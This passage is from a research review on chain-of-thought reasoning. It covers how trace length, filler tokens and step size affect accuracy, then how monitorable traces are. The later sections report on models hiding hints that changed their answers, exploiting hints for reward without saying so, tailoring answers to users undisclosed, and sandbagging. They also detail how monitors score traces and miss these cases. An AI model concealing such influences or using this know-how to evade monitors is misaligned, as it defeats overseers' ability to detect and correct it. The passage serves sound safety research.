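| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +29.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +12.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +1.0 |

Padding recovered essentially none of the gain, except for Mistral-7B, where it recovered about a sixth. Wordier traces helped every model, and the weakest model most, but most of the benefit came from the first 19 words. Even the terse trace raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering immediately. This experiment had no validators, so some of the wordier traces may have contained extra reasoning, such as an intermediate step the terse version skipped.

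Correctness mattered as well. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, models given a trace with a wrong step did worse than models given no trace. This is hard to reconcile with Jin and colleagues' idea that length matters more than accuracy, but the difference probably comes from where the errors were. Theirs were in worked examples, which may not affect how a model solves a different problem, while these were in the trace the model relied on to solve the problem itself.

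Experiments that remove text also suggest that extra words add little when the reasoning is the same. Wang and Reid compressed models' own traces from about 300 words to 27 while preserving the calculations, and found no detectable loss of accuracy. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) describes a method that removes or shortens steps that contribute little. The method cut tokens by 31% to 53% on three tests with similar accuracy, whereas cutting a comparable amount at random reduced accuracy substantially. This difference suggests that accuracy depends on which tokens remain, not only on how many.

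### Filler in newer models

Newer models, however, can benefit from filler, which gives them extra computation but no new content, without any special training. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), models had to answer mostly easy competition problems without writing any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Repeating the problem five times or adding 300 words of meaningless Latin worked equally well.

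Many other models gained little or nothing from filler. On generated arithmetic problems, it raised Opus 4.5 from 46.8% to 58.7% but had no clear effect on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek V3, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8%. Repeating the problem was more reliable, and raised Gemini 3 Pro to 68.3%. Even where filler works, it helps much less than a reasoning trace. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, a gain of 45 points, while filler added 6.

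How much filler helps depends on the task as well as the model. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations in which each unknown depends on the one before. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% with dots or similar filler between the question and the answer. The accuracy of Kimi K2, another large open model, rose from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points when it had to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

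Brauer and colleagues also found the intermediate values in the models' internal activity at the dots used as filler tokens. To test whether the models used these values, they copied the activity at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed DeepSeek V3's answer in about 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other system's answer. So the model was computing at the dots. The pattern resembled the one seen when the model answers immediately, but was spread over more tokens. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared in the internal activity just before the model wrote it.

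Meaningless tokens can improve a model's accuracy even when the model isn't computing with them. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long runs of symbols such as slashes before the question, and six models gained between 0.3 and 2.6 points on MATH-500. They traced the effect to a shift in the activity of the model's first layer, where fewer values stayed close to zero. Making a similar shift without the extra tokens produced similar gains. This is probably a different effect from the one Brauer and colleagues studied, because filler before the question did not help on their tasks.

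### Content or computation?

There is strong evidence that a trace doesn't help merely by adding tokens. But its calculations and results don't explain all of the benefit, because wordier versions of the same calculation sometimes did better. Wang and Reid conclude that traces help mainly through their content, and that well-written prose can help a little more by clarifying the relationships in a problem. Their results fit this conclusion, although the hidden numbers and the disagreement between validators leave the size of the extra benefit uncertain. For a reasoning model's own traces, it seems close to zero.

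Computation may still help in ways these comparisons can't detect. Even the short trace in a matched pair may run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. In Greenblatt's tests, the benefit of filler had mostly levelled off by the time the count reached 300. If extra computation stops helping that early, both traces would get the full benefit, and comparing them would show no difference. The two explanations also overlap, and Wang and Reid accept that behavioural experiments alone may not separate useful prose from useful computation.

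The results also don't mean that models should reason less, because matching the plans leaves out cases where a model uses extra tokens to abandon a bad approach and find a better one. Those cases may account for much of the benefit of reasoning training on hard problems. The rewriting experiment also kept the calculations the same, so it can't show what happens when a trace splits them into smaller steps, which changes how much work the model has to do at each step.

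## How finely should a problem be divided into steps?

Accuracy can rise with the number of reasoning steps while falling with the number of tokens. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. On MATH, accuracy fell as traces grew beyond a certain length. On two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the models that took more steps on average also solved more problems.

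The two patterns can coexist because the models often went back over their work many times within a single step, so a trace with few steps could still have many tokens. Ge and colleagues instructed another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to count each separate calculation or deduction as a step, but not an equation that followed directly from the previous one as part of the same operation. A model that checks 4 × 12 = 48 five times would therefore add many tokens but few or no steps.

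This is good evidence that granularity and verbosity are different, but weaker evidence about how each affects accuracy. The result for steps compares different models, and a more capable model may take more steps and be right more often without the extra steps causing the higher accuracy. The models also did much worse than usual. With a plain prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 52.3% in the tests of the stepwise penalty. Ge and colleagues had the models always write the most likely next token, which can make a model repeat itself over and over. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 reflections such as "Wait" per AIME problem. When the prompt included five worked examples, the average fell to 2.6 and accuracy rose from 10% to 43.3%.

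On easier school problems, accuracy peaked at two or three steps, which is about as many as those problems need. With more steps, the smaller models became much less accurate, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models stayed about as accurate.

### Large steps and many steps

*When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why accuracy might peak at a particular number of steps. A model that tries to do a lot in one step is likely to get that step wrong. Smaller steps are easier, but each one gives the model another chance to make a mistake, for instance by misidentifying what it should work out next.

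A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these two effects combine. Suppose a problem takes *T* = 24 operations, and a model splits them into *N* equal steps. Each step has a chance of (*T*/(*N*·*c*))² of failing because of its size, where *c* is the number of operations at which a single step is certain to fail. Each step also has a 0.02 chance of failing because of a random slip, however small it is. If any failure ruins the answer, accuracy is

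[(1 − (*T*/(*N*·*c*))²) × 0.98]^*N*.

The table compares a weaker model, with *c* = 20, and a stronger one, with *c* = 40.

| Steps | Operations per step | Accuracy, weaker model | Accuracy, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The weaker model does best with eight or nine steps and the stronger one with about four. When failures are rare, the total risk is roughly *T*²/(*N*·*c*²) from the size of the steps plus 0.02·*N* from slips. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

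*N*\* ≈ *T* / (*c*·√0.02),

or about 8.5 steps for the weaker model and 4.2 for the stronger one. A problem twice as long would need twice as many steps. The stronger model also has more to lose from steps that are too small. With 24 steps it is barely more accurate than the weaker model, because by then nearly all the errors are slips, which affect both equally.

Wu and colleagues' own formula has the same structure:

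*A*(*N*) = α · [(1 − *T*/*C*) · (1 − *T*/(*N*·*M*))]^*N*.

Here *M* is the largest number of operations the model can do in one step, *C* is the size of the hardest task its training prepares it for, and α doesn't depend on *N*. The chance of choosing the wrong next sub-problem is *T*/*C*, and the chance of solving a sub-problem incorrectly is *T*/(*N*·*M*). Accuracy peaks at

*N*\* = *T*·*Z* / (*M*·(*Z* + 1)), with *Z* = W₋₁(−(1 − *T*/*C*)/e).

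W₋₁(*x*) is the number *w* ≤ −1 for which *w*·e^*w* = *x*. If *T*/*C* is 0.1, *Z* is about −1.53 and the best step size is about 35% of *M*. A model that can handle at most 12 operations per step would then do best with about four.

The formula predicts that harder problems need more steps and that more capable models need fewer. It also predicts that steps should get larger as problems get harder, because the chance of choosing the wrong sub-problem rises with *T*. In the invented example, that chance is fixed at 0.02, so the best step size for the weaker model is about three operations however long the problem is.

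These predictions are more useful than the accuracies the formula gives. In the formula, halving the size of a step halves its chance of failing but doubles the number of steps, so splitting a problem gains little. Accuracy can never exceed e^(−*T*/*M*), which is 14% for a 24-operation problem when *M* is 12. The invented example squares the size term to avoid this. Wu and colleagues also consider a broader class of error functions, but for those they prove only a lower bound on the best number of steps. That bound rises with difficulty and falls with capability, but the best number need not change with it.

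*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gives a different explanation for a similar peak in accuracy. In this theory, a model chooses among several options at each step, and longer reasoning replaces one large choice with several smaller ones. If the ideal number of options is four, a choice among 64 works best as three successive choices among four, since 4³ = 64. A choice among three is already small enough, and longer reasoning makes it less accurate. The paper's experiments are consistent with an optimal depth but do not prove that one exists, as the paper acknowledges.

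### Testing the prediction

Wu and colleagues tested their theory on small GPT-2 models with five to nine layers, trained to add lists of digits. Each sum had 12 to 80 additions, and the worked solutions had 1 to 12 additions per step. For 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7, a model could take six steps with one addition each or two steps with three additions each. A marker after the question set the step size, so the researchers could change it without changing the problem.

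Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. The best number of steps was higher for longer sums and lower for models with more layers. On sums with 24 additions, one model got 96% right with five steps, 94% with eight, 89% with twelve and 68% with 24. It had been trained on an equal mix of step sizes, but after 40 rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, it favoured the five-step solutions. In another experiment, a six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length outperformed a nine-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths.

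This is the cleanest support for the theory, because only the step size varies. But adding digits involves no planning, and every way of dividing the sum is equally valid. With a real problem, the model also has to find a division that works.

Wu and colleagues then tested the Qwen2.5 models on the hardest problems in MATH. They collected 60 solutions to each problem, using worked examples of three levels of complexity to vary the number of steps, and counted every non-empty line as a step. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with about 14 steps and the 72-billion-parameter model with about 4. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones, and this gap grew with model size, as in the invented example. The best number of steps was also higher for harder problems, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.57 across five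 Qwen and Llama models.

These results are less certain than the ones for addition. In the comparison of model sizes, each model attempted only 30 problems, and the researchers grouped step counts into bins of five. They also identified the best length after seeing the results, which makes that length look better than it would on new attempts. On a hard problem, where nearly all solutions are wrong, one lucky success among a handful of long solutions could determine the "best" length. The worked examples only nudged the models towards more or fewer steps, so some solutions may have grown long because they were already going wrong.

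The step count was still useful for choosing between answers. Wu and colleagues grouped a model's attempts by length, kept the three groups whose answers agreed most, and took the most common answer among them. On 100 GPQA questions, this method was consistently more accurate than a vote among all the attempts.

### Training on finer or coarser traces

Another way to set granularity is to vary the detail in the solutions a model learns from. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, removed steps from training solutions and tested the models on problems of unfamiliar sizes. In one task, models trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers had to find the length of the longest rising sequence in lists of 10. In another, they counted the ways to reach a given position in moves of one, two or three places when some positions were forbidden.

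| Task | Training | Correct, familiar sizes | Correct, unfamiliar sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising sequence | Answers only | 97% | 14% |
| Rising sequence | Full traces | 99.5% | 75% |
| Counting paths | Answers only | 83% | 21% |
| Counting paths | Full traces | 100% | 81% |

The scores for models trained on traces are more impressive because the intermediate values had to be right too. More data did not make up for missing steps, as models trained only on answers got about 30% right on unfamiliar sizes even with 10 million examples. Wang and colleagues also trained models on traces in which each step had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being kept. The models generally did better on unfamiliar sizes when the traces kept more steps.

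Under the theory, this happened because the missing steps forced the models to make jumps that were too large. But deleting steps at random also makes a trace incomplete. A coarser version of the baker's terse trace might merge two operations into (4 × 12) − 6 = 42, whereas a version with a deleted step might go straight from 48 rolls to 84 euros without mentioning the 6 she dropped. Models may have struggled more with the unpredictable gaps than with the size of the steps. The experiment also can't show whether steps can be too small, because none of the traces divided the problem more finely than the full solution.

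Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying granularity alone in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had GPT-4o write solutions at six levels of detail and trained small models on each level. In their example, a town of 684 people grows by 25% and then shrinks by 40%. A simple solution multiplies 684 by 1.25 and the result by 0.60. A detailed one calculates that 171 people arrive, adds them, calculates that 342 leave and subtracts them. The table shows how three of these small models did on GSM8K.

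| Student | Level 1 (simplest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 3B | 18.2% | 22.3% | 23.8% | 22.6% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 49.7% | 52.4% | 53.4% | 52.7% | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.6% | 62.3% | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.3% | 61.0% |

All three did worst with the simplest solutions, and BLOOM and Llama did best at a middle level. Extra length doesn't explain the gains. When Chen and colleagues padded the simplest solutions with filler to about the length of the level 5 solutions, Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.6% to 46.6%. With the level 5 solutions themselves, it reached 52.9%.

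Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger student models benefit from finer detail, while weaker ones learn better from simpler solutions. Wu and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite, that weaker models should need smaller steps. Some tests support Chen and colleagues' conclusion. Llama, the strongest of the three students, did best at the most detailed level on a set of easy arithmetic problems, while BLOOM scored 57.4% on a test of common sense at the simplest level and 51.6% at the most detailed. The GSM8K results are less clear. Llama lost 2.5 points between levels 4 and 6, and many of the differences between neighbouring levels are no larger than the variation between training runs.

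*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers, and learned better from shorter, simpler reasoning. A mixture of long and short traces worked better than either kind alone.

The conflict with the theory may be smaller than it looks, because a student model has to learn to write the trace as well as carry it out. The theory is about which step size works best for a model that can already take steps of any size. A small model might do well with tiny steps if it could produce them reliably, but still fail to learn a long sequence of them from a limited set of examples. The detailed solutions also differed in more than granularity. Chen and colleagues count both extra steps and extra tokens per step as more detail, and the long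 traces that Li and colleagues used may have contained checks and changes of approach. Whatever the explanation, traces that suit the teacher may be too long for a small student model.

### Adding and cutting steps in programming tasks

Xue and colleagues tested six reasoning models on 100 programming tasks, then varied the number of steps in their reasoning. When a model failed a task, they asked it to try again with 10% to 100% more steps. When it succeeded, they asked for fewer and fewer steps to see how far they could cut the trace before the program stopped working.

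Adding steps sometimes helped, but the benefit did not grow steadily with the number of steps. Two Gemini models solved the most extra tasks with 50% to 60% more steps, and R1 with about 80% more, while o3-mini changed little on ordinary tasks. In one case, going from six steps to nine led the model to handle a missing file, an empty file and non-numeric columns, all of which it had overlooked. However, a model may solve a failed task on its second try by luck. Such luck would produce isolated peaks at particular step counts, so these peaks are weak evidence for an optimal number of steps.

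Cutting steps gave a clearer result. On ordinary tasks, many successful programs still worked with 10% to 30% fewer steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tolerated cuts best. On hard tasks, most models failed after a cut of just 10%. This fits the prediction that harder problems need more steps, but the sample had only 14 hard tasks, and each model had solved two to five of them.

The shortened traces also failed in a way that doesn't fit the theory very well. In one example, a model went from seven steps to four and left out reading the input file, saving the output and returning its location. This is a loss of completeness, whereas the theory assumes that a model merges operations into larger steps and gets those steps wrong.

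The models' original attempts at the hard tasks suggest that no single combination of granularity and verbosity is best either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking used more, shorter steps when it succeeded (an average of 13.75 steps of 44 words) than when it failed (8.1 steps of 67 words). Alibaba's QwQ used fewer, longer steps when it succeeded (4.5 steps of 42 words) than when it failed (6.2 steps of 30 words). On ordinary tasks, the number of steps had almost no relationship with success for any model. There were so few hard tasks that some of the contrast between Gemini and QwQ may be chance. If it is real, it goes against a theory in which capability and difficulty alone determine the best number of steps.

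### When a wrong step does not ruin the answer

The theory's strictest assumption is that one wrong step always leads to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured what happened when a trace contained an error near its beginning, middle or end. The model might correct the error, bypass it, or carry it through to the answer.

| Position of the error | Bypassed | Corrected | Carried to the answer |
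|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 37.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Middle | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Late | 53.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

Even early errors carried through to the final answer only about a third of the time. Later errors did so less often, partly because fewer steps remained to build on them, but the task's difficulty mattered more than the error's position. Among late errors with three or four steps left, 4.8% carried through on GSM8K, compared with 38.1% on BBH, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The theory's assumption is therefore more accurate on harder problems.

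In the invented example, suppose that only one failed step in three ruins the answer. The weaker model's accuracy then rises from 0.63 to 0.86 with four steps, from 0.71 to 0.89 with eight, and from 0.58 to 0.84 with 24. The best number of steps hardly changes, because both kinds of failure have become less harmful in the same proportion, but choosing the wrong number lowers accuracy much less. This may be one reason the number of steps mattered so little on Xue and colleagues' ordinary tasks.

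Self-correction can change the best number of steps if it repairs one kind of failure more often than the other. According to a PaperNotes website summary of the 2026 conference version of *When More Is Less*, Wu and colleagues also trained a six-layer model on solutions that sometimes included an error followed by its correction. The best number of steps fell from five to two on sums with 24 additions, and from ten to five on sums with 40. The model could apparently handle much larger steps once it had learned to correct its errors. A reasoning model that checks its work might therefore do best with fewer, larger steps than the original theory suggests, even though the checks make its trace longer.

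Errors in real traces also aren't independent. If a model never notices the dropped rolls in the baker's problem, its answer will be wrong whether it takes three more steps or thirty, so the extra steps do less harm than the formula implies. Wu and colleagues accept that errors depend on one another in practice, and they analyse a version of the theory in which error rates vary from step to step. But they prove only that an upper limit on accuracy rises and then falls in that version, which leaves open whether accuracy itself peaks and, if so, where.

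Accumulating errors may not be the main reason that accuracy falls in long traces. In their experiments with length penalties, Nohara and colleagues found that the accuracy of individual answers peaked at a middle length, but the most common answer across many attempts kept getting more accurate as traces got longer. If longer traces only added errors, we would not expect the most common answer to improve. The result fits better with Ghosal and colleagues' explanation that longer reasoning makes answers more varied. The best amount of reasoning therefore depends on how the answers will be used. Someone who takes the most common answer from many attempts may want longer traces than someone who relies on a single attempt.

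## Does a longer trace reveal more about what the model did?

A trace can improve an answer without showing what led the model to it. To test whether longer traces show more, researchers choose something about the model's behaviour that they can determine without the trace, such as whether a hint changed the answer. A monitor then reads the trace and tries to predict it, and the researchers count how often the prediction is right.

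### How the score works

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of this kind, covering 24 settings. Several later studies have adopted the score it uses, which multiplies two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and is honest on another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating traces and 10 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that flags a share *q* of the traces at random scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 0.25, when it flags half of them.

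The researchers establish the truth in three ways. In an intervention test, they change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect that the change affected the answer. In a process test, experts list the ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to tell which one the model used. For example, a model could solve the baker's problem by multiplying the 42 rolls sold by 2 euros, or by working out that 48 rolls would bring in 96 euros and subtracting 12 for the ones she dropped. In an outcome-property test, the researchers check the output itself, for example to see whether a program cheats its grader, and the monitor has to predict what they find.

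Intervention tests need an extra calculation, because a model may give the hinted answer for its own reasons. Suppose it chooses a certain answer in 25% of attempts without a hint and in 85% with one. Out of 100 attempts with the hint, 85 end in that answer, but about 25 might have done so anyway. The hint therefore accounts for at least

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71,

or 71%, of the hinted answers. The true share could be higher, because the hint may have put the model off that answer in a few attempts and won over more than 60 others. Either way, it would be unfair to expect the monitor to flag all 85, so the score allows for the fact that the hint caused only some of them.

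These percentages are also only estimates. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI samples 30 attempts with the hint and 30 without. A hint with no effect will seem to have a positive effect about half the time. OpenAI's original method kept all such cases, so monitors lost points for missing an influence that did not exist.

The revised method uses 18 attempts of each kind to decide whether the effect is clear enough to count, and the other 12 to calculate the score. A hint that makes the model give an answer 85% of the time instead of 25% would easily pass, but an increase from 25% to 35% usually would not, because the estimated increase has a standard error of about 15 points. The change removed OpenAI's earlier finding that monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run, on a test of whether models deliberately underperform.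 The model had almost stopped underperforming by then, so there was too little left to detect.

### Longer traces are usually easier to monitor

OpenAI found that monitorability improved as models wrote longer traces. The researchers varied the length by changing the reasoning effort, so they could compare a model with itself on the same tasks. That is better evidence than comparing a verbose model with a terse one, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of length, because a model that reasons for longer may also behave differently. For example, if it follows bad hints less often, the remaining cases may be easier or harder to detect than the ones that disappeared.

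In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Monitors also gained more from their own extra reasoning when they could see the trace. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a safety report published with the model, likewise reports that longer traces were generally easier to monitor and that traces were much more informative than actions.

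Readers who see only the final answer can also miss that the model was given a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Words connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. These words can show only that the model mentioned the hint, not that the hint influenced its answer.

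Traces are not always this useful. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. This evidence was either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of a search of the user's emails. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged how much eight of the models had tailored their answers to the user.

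With the trace, the monitor scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. The trace added only 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points in every condition. Both monitors could see the user's preference and the final answer, so they could often guess that the preference had influenced the answer. A trace probably adds more when the rest of the conversation contains fewer clues.

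OpenAI also tried asking questions afterward to get more text, such as whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. The model could still see its original trace when it replied. These follow-up questions made the model easier to monitor, especially at low effort, and repeating them helped further. Most of the benefit came from the trace the model wrote before replying, with less from the reply itself. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Asking for disclosure in advance was less dependable in Gema and colleagues' tests. Instructing models to attribute each piece of relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in openness between preferences from tools and preferences from users in seven of 15 models, but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

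### What OpenAI's results leave open

OpenAI used its own models as monitors, and most of the models they monitored were also OpenAI's. The researchers also tested three models from other developers whose full traces they could read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on R1's traces. They judged most leading reasoning models to be fairly monitorable. But monitors from other developers might miss different things, and traces might be easier for a monitor to interpret when they come from a model with similar training.

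Monitorability also varied with the property being monitored. It was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a model goes along with a user's moral judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol was less monitorable than GPT-5.5 on this test, and it also wrote shorter traces. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, most, but not all, of the difference disappeared. GPT-5.6 Sol more often reasoned about the moral question without writing that the user's suggestion had affected its conclusion.

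In another test, patients proposed their own diagnosis. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the patient's diagnosis, then presented its conclusion as following from the clinical evidence alone. GPT-5.6 Sol more often connected its conclusion to the patient's diagnosis, and its traces were easier for the monitor to judge. Both models' traces showed what the patient thought, but that isn't enough to establish whether it affected the model's conclusion.

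Each evaluation covers one property, and many kinds of misbehaviour remain untested. Some scores also rest on very few cases. In one test of whether models promise to keep working after the conversation ends, GPT-5.6 Sol made such promises so rarely that each of its scores depended on two to five examples.

### Smaller models that reason for longer

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may be able to do internally what a smaller model has to write down. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models with increasing amounts of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The largest used about 100 times as much compute for this as the smallest. OpenAI then trained all of them with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of effort and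 compared the monitorability of models that were equally good at GPQA, AIME 2025 and competitive programming.

In general, a developer could replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort and get similar results, with traces that are easier to monitor. The smaller model takes less compute per token, but it generated enough extra tokens to use more compute overall. If the developer instead spent that additional compute on making the large model reason for longer, the results would be slightly better than the smaller model's, but the traces would be harder to monitor. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up for better monitoring a monitorability tax.

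Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed problem would do. It may make sense for an agent that can delete files, but few people would accept it for a model that answers trivia questions. The smaller model may also take longer to finish, which OpenAI left out of the comparison.

The experiment also has some weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend in monitorability, perhaps by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so a smaller model that matched a larger one on these tests might do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Model size and trace length also changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from length alone.

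### Long traces that don't mention the hint

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also found that models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

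A model that switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint has to justify that answer some other way, which could take more words than mentioning the hint would. Question difficulty could also explain the extra length. As with accuracy, harder questions tend to produce longer traces, and models may also mention hints less often on them.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) provides some evidence for this second explanation. The researchers used the same score as OpenAI, but with a Qwen model as the monitor. Two small reasoning models were harder to monitor on GPQA than on easier science questions, and on large logic puzzles than on small ones. The researchers suggest that when a model can't work out an answer reliably, it may fall back on the hint without mentioning it. If so, long traces would leave out the hint more often even if extra length never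 caused an omission.

Young's own results show little relationship between trace length and disclosure across models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged that its answer depended on the hint. The table lists the three models with the longest traces and the three with the shortest.

| Model | Median reasoning tokens | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
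|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 3,818 | 56.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2,888 | 68.3% |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 951 | 84.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% |

The three verbose models averaged 69% and the three terse ones 66%, but models within each group differed by much more than that. gpt-oss-120b acknowledged hints far more often than OLMo 3 7B while using about a quarter as many tokens. These figures compare different models, so we can't tell from them what happens when one model writes more.

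The kind of hint mattered much more. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's other method was to search for typical phrases first and pass only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. By that count, 97.3% of traces acknowledged the professor. Most of the traces the two methods classified differently presumably mentioned the professor without making clear that the answer depended on that opinion. For R1, the two methods gave 74.8% and 94.8%, both far above the 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

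Young cut the traces to 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,250 tokens, before showing them to the panel. If Claude also saw shortened traces, it could have missed acknowledgments that came late in the longest ones, which would make verbose models look less open than they are.

### What happens when the same model writes more

Gema and colleagues measured how often a model's answer followed the user's preference without a stated decision to do so in the trace. When gpt-oss-120b went from medium to high effort, its traces became about six times as long and this rate fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on how the preference reached the model. The smaller gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern. Both models followed preferences about as often at high effort as at medium, but stated the decision more often.

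This supports OpenAI's finding, using models that anyone can run and a judge from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5. But Gema and colleagues can't tell whether the longer traces were more open or just gave the judge more text in which to find something that looked like a stated decision.

Other models did not follow the pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change at higher effort, and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, improved in only one of four conditions. Both had room to improve. When they had to infer a preference from raw material in a tool result, such as emails, about a quarter of their answers at the lower setting followed the preference without a stated decision to do so. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's traces grew by at most half and Inkling's by at most 2.7 times, so a larger increase might have helped.

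How often a model disclosed what influenced its answer could depend more on where the information came from than on how much the model wrote. Gema and colleagues put the same text in either the user's message or a tool result. When the text came from a tool, all 15 models were less likely to state that they had decided to tailor the answer. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B, and it persisted at every effort level the researchers tried. Agents often get much of their information from tools, so they may disclose less about what influenced them than tests with hints in the user's message would suggest.

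Allowing longer traces during training can reduce a model's monitorability. Xiong and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three different caps on response length. The table shows how monitorable each version was on four kinds of test questions.

| Cap in training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
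| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The model trained with the highest cap was slightly better at the tasks but the hardest to monitor. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a looser cap lets a model ramble, which makes its traces harder to interpret. They changed the cap during training, whereas OpenAI made an already trained model reason for longer, so the two studies address different questions. Xiong and colleagues' result comes from one small model, and all the scores are low, given that tossing a coin would get 0.25.

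Some of the variation in such scores may have little to do with reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that the more monitorable versions of their models paid more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and less attention to the trace while answering. Most of these tests put the hint in the prompt, so a model that often refers back to its prompt could score well even if its answer doesn't depend much on its trace.

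### Faithful but incomplete

A test with hints can show whether a trace mentions one particular influence, but an answer usually depends on several factors. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025), Austin Meek and colleagues therefore scored both whether the trace acknowledges a hint that changed the answer and whether it covers the factors needed to solve the task. They call the second quality verbosity, although it refers to completeness rather than wordiness. According to Young, their main finding is that a model can look faithful but remain hard to monitor because it omits key factors, and that models from different families differ sharply.

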